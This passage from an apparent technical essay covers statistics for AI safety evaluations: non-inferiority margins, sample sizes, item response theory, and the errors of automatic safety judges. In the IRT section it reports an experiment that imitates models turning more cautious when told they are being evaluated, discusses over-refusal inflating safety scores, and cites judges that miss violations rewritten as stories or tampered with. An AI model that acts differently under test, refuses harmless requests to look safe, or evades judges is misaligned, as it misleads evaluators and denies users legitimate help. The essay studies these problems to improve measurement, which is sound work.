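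Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could choose one that the interval satisfies. The EMA also warns against switching to non-inferiority after a trial has failed to show superiority. A paper that set out to show a gain in helpfulness and ends by calling the two arms comparable has made that switch. Researchers who add a margin late should disclose it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, adopted a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the results were known, and it labels the analysis as exploratory.

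Fixing the margin in advance does not protect against a poor test. Careless measurement usually hides a real gain in a superiority trial, but in a non-inferiority trial it can hide a real loss and so produce a false success. A saturated safety test creates the same risk. Anthropic's old browser test, for instance, would have supported a claim of non-inferiority between models that later differed greatly when professionals attacked them.

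Medical researchers guard against this with a third arm that receives a placebo. An evaluator can include a model known to be less safe, and if the test fails to separate it from the baseline, a finding of non-inferiority on that test means little. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a check of this kind. On the same 635 items and with a 5-point margin, its test found one system equivalent to GPT-5.2 but did not find a weaker system equivalent.

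### How many prompts a margin requires

Suppose both arms are truly safe on 98% of harmful requests, and the researchers want to show that A is less than one point worse. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority when A is a full point worse, and want an 80% chance (the *power*) of declaring it when the arms are equal. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. If each arm answers its own independent sample of prompts, the number needed per arm is

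*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400

The 5% here is one-sided. Drug regulators normally require 2.5%, which raises the number of prompts needed to about 3,100. The number also depends on the true difference. If A is really half a point less safe, the researchers need more than four times as many prompts to show that the loss is under one point. If A is really a point safer, fewer than 500 are enough.

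Giving both arms the same prompts usually reduces these numbers. Prompts on which both arms succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference between the scores, so the noise comes only from prompts on which they disagree. The share of prompts on which they disagree, *d*, replaces 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 in the formula. If each arm fails on 2% of prompts and half of each arm's failures are shared, *d* is 2%.

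| Margin | Prompts per arm, separate samples | Prompts in a shared set, half of failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 610 | 310 |
| 1 point | 2,420 | 1,240 |
| 0.5 points | 9,700 | 4,950 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The smallest entry is probably too low, because 310 prompts would produce only about six violations per arm, and the normal approximation is poor with so few.

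Miller calls the gain from pairing a "free" reduction in variance, because models tend to agree on which questions are hard. Singh measured this gain in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. At the typical rate of disagreement, a 2-point margin required 1,855 paired items, compared with 7,722 under the formula for independent samples. These numbers are somewhat too low for the equivalence claims Singh has in mind, because equivalence requires passing two tests, one against each end of the margin, and the formula provides 80% power for only one. An 80% chance of passing both when the true difference is zero requires about 39% more items. Pairing may also help less in safety tests than in Singh's comparisons, because a new safety method can change which requests a model mishandles, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed if the two arms' failures are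 unrelated.

The exact McNemar test suits paired results because it tests whether the disagreements favour one arm more often than coin flips would. In the running example, the p-value depends on whether A's one violation was on a prompt that B also failed, which the published totals don't show. If it was, there are five disagreements, all in A's favour, and the p-value is 0.06. If it wasn't, A wins six disagreements and loses one, and the p-value is 0.13. Even with pairing, neither p-value is low enough to support the claim that A is safer. The normal approximation would give a p-value of 0.025 in the first case, which would count as significant.

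### Claims about both scores

"Safer and no less helpful" combines a claim of superiority on safety with a claim of non-inferiority on helpfulness. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make classification decisions, similarly defines an "efficiency gain" as a new method achieving a non-inferior outcome while using significantly less of at least one resource.

The usual procedure is an *intersection-union test*. Researchers test each part of the joint claim separately at the 5% level and make the claim only if both tests pass. They don't need to correct for running two tests. If the joint claim is false, at least one of its parts is false, and the test of that part will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. The two tests can't both pass more often than that one does, so researchers will wrongly make the joint claim at most 5% of the time.

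The same reasoning fails for a claim that A is better on *at least one* score. There are then two chances of a false success, and if the tests are independent, the overall error rate rises from 5% to almost 10%. A "Pareto improvement", which OpenAI claimed for GPT-6 Astra, requires non-inferiority on both scores and superiority on at least one. The non-inferiority tests need no correction, but the superiority tests do unless the author named the score in advance.

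A joint claim is harder to establish than either of its parts. Two independent tests with 80% power will both pass only 64% of the time, so each needs about 90% power to give the pair 80%. Suppose A's true safety score is 99.5% and B's is 97%, both are helpful on 84% of harmless requests, and the helpfulness margin is 5 points. With separate samples and a one-sided 5% level, the researchers would need about 470 harmful and 920 harmless requests per arm. The running example has only 200 of each, and A's helpfulness result falls far short of showing non-inferiority at this margin, so the joint claim fails.

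Showing non-inferiority in every policy area gets harder as the number of areas grows. With 16 independent tests, each with 80% power, the chance of passing all of them is less than 3%, even when the arms are equally safe in every area.

Authors may want to allow a wider margin on helpfulness when there is a large gain in safety, and the regulators differ somewhat on this. The FDA says that a larger margin may be justified if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, for example on safety. EMA does not accept an advantage that researchers only assume when planning the trial. It advises them to test for the advantage directly and then weigh it against any loss. EMA's approach suits language models better, because a margin widened for an expected safety gain would stay wide even if the gain never appeared.

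### The objection that safety margins are arbitrary

Statisticians in the drug industry have complained about non-inferiority margins for years. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, their European federation, EFSPI, called the choice of an acceptable loss "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version did not provide a new definition.

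The objection is stronger for safety. A one-point margin means the researchers would accept almost one more violation in every 100 harmful requests, and it is hard to say why that would be tolerable when two more would not. The FDA guidance is of little direct help because it covers drug effectiveness and explicitly excludes safety. The EMA covers safety and asks for a margin based on an acceptable increase in risk, but someone still has to decide what increase is acceptable.

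An author who reports "no significant difference" without stating a margin is still using one, set implicitly by the size of the test. With 200 prompts per arm and scores around 98%, a new method can score more than 2.5 points lower on safety before the difference becomes significant. Smaller tests can miss even larger losses. A declared margin may be debatable, but readers can see it and reject it.

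Researchers can also report the smallest margin that their data support and let readers decide whether it is acceptable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, does this explicitly so that the researchers do not choose the margin. For A's helpfulness, the margin would be 13.7 points, which readers could compare with their own tolerance. The EMA is cautious about basing conclusions on the observed interval, because doing so can raise the error rate when a trial has further outcomes to test. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods that remain valid when the margin depends on the data.

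Some requests may have no acceptable margin. If a single violation could contribute to mass casualties, a developer can't justify a new method by showing that it fails only slightly more often than the old one. A test of ordinary size can't show that such failures never happen, since even 3,000 responses without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000. In these categories the average matters less than the individual failures, so evaluators should examine each failure and keep searching for more.

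## Telling systems apart when they all score near 100%

When the best systems all score near 100%, an evaluator can try to tell them apart by adding prompts, switching to harder prompts, grading how severe each failure is, or modelling each prompt individually. Adding similar prompts helps slowly, because detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many prompts. The other methods aim to get more information from each prompt. Evaluators can calculate how much information a prompt provides using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing.

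### The two-parameter model

In an exam, IRT explains candidates' answers by their ability and by the properties of the questions. In a safety test, the candidates are language models and the questions are prompts. The two-parameter model gives the probability that a system responds safely to a prompt as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The system's *latent trait*, θ, is a quantity that nobody observes directly. The prompt's *difficulty*, b, is the value of θ at which a system responds safely half the time. Its *discrimination*, a, determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. The software estimates all of these together from a table of which systems responded safely to which prompts.

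The *information* that a prompt provides about a system's θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of θ is 1/√(total information), where the total is summed over all the prompts. A prompt's information is greatest when P is 50%, where it equals a²/4, and approaches zero as P approaches 100%. The table below compares four invented prompts, given to one system with θ = 2 and another with θ = 3.

| Prompt | a | b | P if θ = 2 | P if θ = 3 | Information at θ = 2 |
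|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −3 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.0066 |
| Well matched | 1 | 2 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 0.25 |
| Well matched, sharper | 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 1.00 |
| Too hard | 1 | 7 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.0066 |

About 38 easy prompts provide as much information as one well-matched prompt, and 150 provide as much as the sharper one. With 200 easy prompts, the standard error of θ is 0.87, nearly as large as the difference between the two systems, compared with 0.14 for 200 well-matched prompts. Prompts that are far too hard are as uninformative as easy ones, because both systems fail them.

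Evaluators can use the formula to save money through *adaptive testing*, in which software picks the prompt with the most information at the current estimate of θ, records the response, updates the estimate and repeats. This works only if the test contains suitable prompts. If every prompt is easy for the best systems, the software can only choose among prompts that provide little information about them.

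### Estimates for the safest systems

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 systems on each. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts written by people, 67 of 77 systems had safety scores above 0.95, but their θ estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, 19 systems scored above 0.95, and their θ estimates were also widely spread.

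Part of this spread is only a change of scale. Suppose the 200 harmful requests in the running example all have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1. The estimate of θ then depends only on the safety score *s*, through ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches differences near 100%. A's 2.5-point lead over B becomes 1.8 units. But the standard error stretches too, to 1.1 units, so the lead is 1.7 standard errors, slightly less than the 1.9 from the plain scores.

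Spagliardi and colleagues illustrate the resolution gained from item response theory (IRT) with scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which can be almost five units apart on the IRT scale. On 1,000 prompts, though, those scores mean 43 failures and one failure, a difference of more than six standard errors that is detectable without IRT. Systems are harder to tell apart when their failure counts are closer, such as one and three.

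IRT can help in these cases because it doesn't weight all prompts equally. When systems answer the same prompts, each system's responses affect its estimated θ only through the sum of the discriminations of the prompts it handled safely. Two systems with three failures each will get different estimates if one of them failed on more discriminating prompts. Surprisingly, the difficulty of the failed prompts makes no difference: a failure on a very easy prompt lowers the estimate no more than one on a very hard prompt with the same discrimination.

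The finer ranking therefore depends on how accurately the prompts' discriminations are estimated. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested the stability of these estimates by splitting the systems into two halves and fitting the model to each. On HarmBench, the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept 38% of it in the other. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the figure was 28%. Adding a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible, raised the figures to 76% and 68%. Even with the prior, the model overestimates the discrimination of the prompts that matter most for the ranking.

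The estimates of θ also need a prior. For a system with no failures, a higher θ always fits the data better, so without a prior the estimate is infinite. Spagliardi and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how much the choice of prior matters in the running example, assuming that all requests have a discrimination of 1 and that a system with θ = 0 is safe on 95% of them.

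| Safe responses | θ without a prior | θ with a wide prior (standard deviation 2) | θ with the usual prior (standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 of 200 (B) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 199 of 200 (A) | 2.35 | 1.95 | 1.45 |
| 200 of 200 | infinite | 2.73 | 1.77 |

The prior barely affects B, which has six failures, but it lowers A's estimate a lot. For the same responses, A's lead over B is 1.8, 1.4 or 1.0 units, depending on the prior.

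On Anthropic Red Team, the usual prior fits the systems badly. It implies that about 12% of systems have a θ above 1.19, but at least 67 of the 77 were at or above that value. The "standard units" Spagliardi and colleagues use for the spread are therefore units of the prior, not standard deviations of real systems. A five-unit gap between two systems doesn't necessarily mean they would behave very differently in use.

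The checks also do not establish that the new order at the top is more accurate, because both use the plain safety score as the benchmark for IRT, which is supposed to improve on that score. The estimates of θ rank the systems almost as the plain scores do, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Adaptive testing with only six of the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.91. No system scored above 0.95 on that benchmark, however, so this is evidence that adaptive testing needs fewer prompts, not that it separates systems better near the ceiling.

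Capability tests allow a better check. Spagliardi and colleagues adapted their method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), which measured models at many points during training. More training should usually make a model more capable, so a good measure should keep rising. With ten items per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and measured performance was 0.76 for Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method and 0.48 for an earlier method of choosing items. Nobody has a comparable independent ordering of systems by safety. The nearest substitute would be to test whether, among systems near 100%, θ predicts failures on new harmful requests better than the plain score does.

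### Safety or strictness

Even a precise and stable estimate of θ needs interpretation. The model assumes that a single trait explains why some systems pass more prompts than others, but it doesn't identify that trait. On a test of harmful requests, the trait could be the ability to recognise and avoid harm, or a general readiness to refuse.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have the best evidence because they included a test of over-refusal. They ran 192 systems on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark. For the 134 systems with complete results, they then used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying factors that account for the correlations among many measures. Three factors explained 77% of the variance in the estimates, compared with 69% for two and 47% for one.

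Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a system refuses harmful requests, lie at one end of the strictness factor, and their estimates correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which a system passes by answering harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the other end. Its correlations with the two refusal tests are between −0.67 and −0.77, so systems that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to do badly at answering harmless ones. The researchers caution that the names only summarise the pattern and that they can't tell from their data whether there are two factors or three. The opposition between OR-Bench-Hard and the refusal tests is more robust, because it appeared even when they fitted a model with a single trait directly to all the prompts.

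One of their experiments shows how easily strictness can raise θ. To imitate models that behave differently when they detect a test, they used a system prompt announcing an evaluation and demanding maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every request, the estimate of θ on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units and a maximum of 3.94, even though no one had retrained the models or improved their judgement about which requests are harmful. Those increases are a large share of the range that Spagliardi and colleagues found among systems above 0.95, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

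IRT includes a check for odd response patterns, called *person-fit*, which flags systems that fail easy prompts while passing difficult ones. It flagged at least 80% of runs in which models were cautious on only some requests, but 35% of runs in which they were uniformly cautious. A uniformly strict system is hard to distinguish from an ordinary system with a higher θ.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It tested 61 configurations of 16 models on the 315 prompts of the MultiJail benchmark, in ten languages, and concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional, since systems that refuse one type of harm generally refuse the others. This is evidence that the prompts measure the same trait. But MultiJail has no separate test of over-refusal, so that trait could be a general readiness to refuse rather than safety.

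Their work also shows how harmless prompts can enter a safety test. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to prevent criminals from using the user's credit card details. Refusing such a request counts as safe. If the judge also marks answers to it as unsafe, the request will look difficult in an IRT fit, because sensible systems answer it, and a system can raise its θ by refusing. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination in capability tests were mislabelled, so the IRT model gave these errors little weight. That protection could fail in a safety test, because strict systems would consistently refuse a mislabelled harmless request and others would answer it, which gives it a high discrimination. Near 100%, where few prompts still separate the systems, a handful of these requests could determine the order.

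The correlations don't prove that every high estimate comes from strictness. A correlation of −0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained, and the 134 systems include small and old models, so the relationship may be different among the best ones. Some systems improve on both tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did over Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's harder prompts. So a higher θ supports the claim that a system is safer only if there is also evidence that it doesn't refuse more harmless requests.

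The running example includes no such evidence for A. An evaluator could count the refusals among A's 44 unhelpful responses and then read the five or six harmful requests on which only B failed. If B gave dangerous help there, A avoided real harm, but if the requests were borderline and B's answers were harmless, A's higher safety estimate mostly reflects strictness.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a model for traits that a system can have too much of. Their own experiments concern other tendencies, such as risk aversion, but the idea suits refusals well. Each task has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and apart from a scaling factor the probability of success is

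P = σ(a(θ − *l*)) × σ(a(*u* − θ))

which is high only when θ lies between the limits. As *u* goes to infinity, the formula becomes the two-parameter model. A test made entirely of harmful requests is such a case, since no amount of strictness ever counts as a failure. Harmless requests provide the missing upper limit.

### Grading severity

A judge that uses several grades instead of safe and unsafe can separate systems that pass the same prompts. The corresponding IRT model, the *graded response model*, gives each prompt a separate threshold for every step of the scale:

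P(grade of at least *k*) = σ(a(θ − b*ₖ*))

With two grades, only one threshold remains and the formula becomes the two-parameter model, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains. Each additional threshold works rather like another prompt of a different difficulty. Spagliardi and colleagues lost the information from these additional thresholds by counting only the highest safety category as safe and merging the others, which they list as a limitation.

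The extra grades help only if the judge uses them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade responses from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal). Most responses got a 1 or a 5, so the graded model ranked the systems almost exactly as a simple model that only separated safe from unsafe responses did. Their scale also reserves the top grade for refusals, so it can't reward a system for finding a safe way to help.

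When systems score near 100%, grading only the violations has little value because there are so few. A and B have seven between them, so the scale has to separate the safe responses into grades too.

Average severity can also mislead when it is calculated only over violations. Suppose five of B's six violations were mild and one was severe, while A's single violation was severe. A would have the higher average severity, even though it had as many severe violations as B and no mild ones. Yuan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's method reduced the severity of the remaining failures. That is useful, but the number of severe violations per 1,000 responses would be easier to compare between arms.

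Graded judgements also need checking. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), an automatic severity grader made 329 errors on responses, and 233 of these were safe responses marked as harmful. Such errors can outnumber the real violations of a nearly perfect system. Agreement between judges is not enough to validate a scale either. *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of language models as raters, found scales on which the models agreed closely but the steps were out of order, so a higher grade didn't always mean a higher level of the trait. Merging adjacent grades can fix this, but it removes some of the resolution the grades were meant to provide.

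### Harder prompts

Harder prompts are usually the most effective remedy for a saturated test because their difficulty is closer to the ability (θ) of the best systems, where each response provides the most information. Developers have chosen this approach for their replacement sets.

A prompt can be hard because the request disguises its purpose, develops over a long conversation, or falls in an area where people disagree about what is harmful. A system that handles disguised requests well may handle long conversations badly, so the new ranking can differ from the old one without either being wrong. On borderline requests, the system that looks safest may simply be the one that refuses most, so an evaluator who adds harder harmful prompts should also add harder harmless ones.

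Scores on a new set also can't be compared directly with earlier results. A fall from 0.99 on the old set to 0.85 on the new one could come entirely from the change in prompts. To avoid this, a developer can run both sets on the same systems for a time. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and reported results on both sets for the new and older models.

IRT offers a more formal link. Prompts that appear in both sets and work the same way in each can serve as *anchors*, which put all the estimates of θ on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues used 40 anchors to compare languages, choosing the prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least, and tested this procedure in simulations. When half of the prompts changed in difficulty, equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had changed. When all the changes went in the same direction, 60% were, which is worse than choosing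 at random.

The second case is a real danger for safety tests. If developers train new models on material that resembles an old public set, most of its prompts will become easier together, and the evaluator may mistake the change for an improvement in θ. A developer who wants to link two sets should also introduce the harder one before the old one saturates. Zhang and colleagues considered only prompts that drew safe responses between 5% and 95% of the time, since more extreme ones provide too little information to fix a scale, and a saturated set may have almost no prompts left in that range.

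## Errors made by the model that grades the answers

Confidence intervals and IRT models usually treat every verdict as correct, but an automatic judge sometimes flags a safe response or misses an unsafe one. A larger test doesn't solve this, because the number of mistakes grows with the number of prompts.

### How judge errors change a violation rate

Let α be the true violation rate, meaning the share of responses that a careful expert would call unsafe under the written policy. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags. Unsafe responses make up α of the total and safe ones make up 1 − α, so on average

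observed violation rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses.

| True violation rate | Violations caught | False flags | Observed violation rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.40% | 0.97% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 0.40% | 1.00% | 1.4% | 71% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.00% | 1.0% | 100% |

A system with a true violation rate of 3% commits six times as many violations as one with a rate of 0.5%, but with this judge it appears to commit only 2.4 times as many.

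False positives cap the average safety score at 99% with this judge, even for a system that never commits a violation. Safety training can raise that figure only by making safe responses easier to recognise. Missed violations inflate the score. Without any false positives, a true violation rate of 3% would be measured as 2.4%. The two effects cancel at a true rate of 4.8%, so the score understates the safety of systems with lower violation rates and overstates the safety of those with higher rates.

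Pinterest uses a language model to label samples of the content its users see, where policy violations are also rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes the labeller's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. Experts who review these false positives typically find borderline material, so wrongly flagged content isn't always harmless.

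If the judge flags nothing, the main concern is missed violations. After 200 responses without a flag, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1.5% on the flag rate. The limit on the true violation rate is 1.5% divided by the judge's TPR, which is 1.9% for a judge that catches 80% of violations and 7.5% for one that catches 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, describes a judge like the second, which recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A reader who sees a rate of 0% can't put any limit on the true rate without either the judge's TPR or human labels.

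### When the errors differ between systems

If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for both arms, the observed difference between their rates is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.79 for the judge above. The observed difference therefore has the right sign but is too small.

This reassurance does not hold if the judge makes different errors on different systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems are both unsafe in 50% of cases and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the first system's violations and wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses, while for the second system it catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy on each system would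 not reveal this difference.

When scores are near 100%, much smaller differences in the judge's error rates can create a false lead. In the running example, the judge flagged 0.5% of A's responses and 3.0% of B's. Both arms could have a true violation rate of 0.5% if the judge catches 80% of violations from either arm but wrongly flags 0.1% of A's safe responses and 2.6% of B's. The judge would then be more than 97% accurate on both arms, yet A's entire lead would come from the judge's errors.

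A new safety method could easily cause such a difference by changing how the model writes. If A refuses in one sentence while B explains what it can't help with and why, the judge has more text to misinterpret in B's response. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often classified safe responses from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system.

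### How reliable safety judges are

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style affects four widely used safety judges in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. A human annotator agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of the rewritten responses, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful.

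| Judge | Violations missed, original style | Violations missed, story style | Safe responses flagged, original style | Safe responses flagged, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The bullet lists made little difference, and the news style mainly affected the HarmBench classifier. Eiras and colleagues gave no error bars because they ran the judges without randomness, but a sample of only 50 harmful responses also creates uncertainty. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18, an increase too large to attribute to chance. WildGuard's rose from 1 to 6, for which an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of at least 0.06. In a separate experiment, deliberately tampering with the responses made WildGuard miss every harmful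 one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) made a much larger comparison with human labels and found that four judges did only slightly better than chance. The study used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests to four open models, then tested the judges on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly judged 45% of one model's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of another's.

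These results come from responses that are harder to grade than ordinary ones, so they don't show that judges guess at random on ordinary responses. People labelled a response only if another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged it. This saved a lot of labelling, but it removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and kept the safe responses that one judge had wrongly flagged and others were likely to flag too. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 1% of safe responses, and half of their false flags fall on the same ones. The second judge is then wrong on half of the safe responses that the first one flagged, even though it is right on 99% of all safe responses.

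The paper's label counts are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 6,642 labels, which matches the sum of the two batches described, but the introduction gives 6,442. The dataset description lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are probably right, because Schwinn and colleagues observe that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises. If so, 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false.

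This high share of false flags matters most for tests that count a request as a failure if any of several attempts is flagged. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, 100 safe responses to the same request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false flag. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct, the attack that had looked most successful against one model became the least successful. Their correction can't account for missed violations because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed.

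The error rates in these studies don't transfer directly to system cards. A judge with an FPR of 12%, like WildGuard's on the original responses, could never report an average safety score above 88%, yet developers routinely report more than 99%. Their judges must make far fewer false positives in those tests, where many responses are probably plain refusals. If a judge flags a larger share of unsafe responses than of safe ones, its FPR can't exceed the share of all responses it flags. That limit is about 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's harder test. The score doesn't limit the rate of missed violations in this way, so the miss rates in these studies are the greater worry for system cards.

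### Judges of helpfulness

The same equation applies to the share of responses that a judge marks as helpful. Suppose the judge marks 90% of helpful responses as helpful, but also 30% of unhelpful ones. If the true helpfulness scores of B and A were 90% and 80%, the judge would report 84% and 78%, which are their scores in the running example. A real loss of 10 points would then look like a loss of 6.

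The judge's errors shrink the observed difference between the models, which makes non-inferiority easier to claim, as careless measurement does in a drug trial. With this judge, a 5-point margin on the observed scores would allow a true loss of more than 8 points. Researchers who claim that a safer model is no less helpful should set the margin for the true difference and then calculate the corresponding margin for the observed difference.

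Mean grades are also limited because judges use only a few of the available values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave two responses to the same prompt identical grades 67% of the time. In the reference scores supplied with the data, only 16% of such pairs were tied. Grades often bunch near the top of the scale, which hides differences between good answers, as Yuan and colleagues' top grade of 4 does.

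A judge's grades can agree well with reference scores overall but poorly among answers to the same prompt. The correlation between the judge's grades and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences in answer quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can still be appropriate for comparing averages over many prompts. When two arms have nearly equal averages, though, the judge's ability to tell their answers apart on the same prompt matters a great deal.

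One remedy is to show the judge both responses and ask which is better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the reference favoured one response but the separate grades were tied, the pairwise judge almost always made a choice, and its accuracy was 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish between many responses that it had graded the same. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raised the overall results. The benefit was also less consistent when Landesberg used pairwise judgments to choose among four responses.

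Pairwise judging doesn't always remove ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested how language models assess the relevance of search results. The models declared ties in about 24% to 45% of pairs, and did so more often when the two results were closer in quality. When they did choose, they were usually correct.

More seriously, comparisons can reward superficial qualities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier findings that pairwise judgments agree better with human judgments than separate grades do, but are more biased towards long answers and certain tones. They can also depend on which response comes first, so evaluators often run each comparison in both orders. If a safety method adds warnings and background to every answer, a judge may rate the longer answers as more helpful. Evaluators can check for this by comparing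 answers of similar length.

A pairwise result also doesn't show how good either arm is. If A wins half of its comparisons with B, both could be excellent or useless. Evaluators who use comparisons to separate two arms should therefore keep an absolute helpfulness score too.

### Correcting a score with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the equation for the observed rate can be solved for the true one. With *p* as the observed violation rate,

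estimated α = (*p* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates from imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, estimating the judge's error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have graded. The paper's examples measure the share of correct answers rather than the share of violations, but the algebra is the same.

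The corrected estimate has more uncertainty than the raw score, because the error rates are estimates too. For a test of *n* responses and a calibration set with *m*₀ safe and *m*₁ unsafe responses, the standard error is approximately

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ) / (TPR − FPR)

The first term under the root comes from the test, and the other two come from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. In their simulations, these 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored judge error almost never contained it in the same simulations, except at a few true scores.

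Suppose the judge in the running example flagged 80 of 100 unsafe responses and 5 of 500 safe ones in a calibration set.

| Arm | Observed violation rate | Corrected violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| A | 0.5% | −0.6% | 0% to 2.7% |

B's interval now includes zero, so all six of its flags could be false. A's estimate is negative because the judge would be expected to wrongly flag about two of 200 safe responses, but it flagged only one of A's. That could be chance, or the judge's false positive rate could be lower for A than in the calibration set.

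Negative estimates also occur in real studies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction when measuring how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labelling form also showed labellers the judge's verdict, which may have influenced them. Labellers should see neither the verdict nor the name of the arm.

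#### Why the correction is unstable near 0%

When violations are rare, the corrected violation rate depends heavily on the grader's false positive rate (FPR). If the true FPR is 1%, an estimate from 500 safe responses has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. For a system with a true violation rate of 0.5%, underestimating the FPR by that much raises the corrected rate to about 1.1%, and overestimating it by the same amount lowers the corrected rate to just below zero.

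*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when evaluators assume slightly wrong error rates. A small error in the false positive rate causes (1 − α)/α times as much bias as an equal error in the true positive rate, where α is the true violation rate. When α is 0.5%, the bias is 199 times as large. A calibration set for a nearly saturated safety test therefore needs many more safe responses than unsafe ones.

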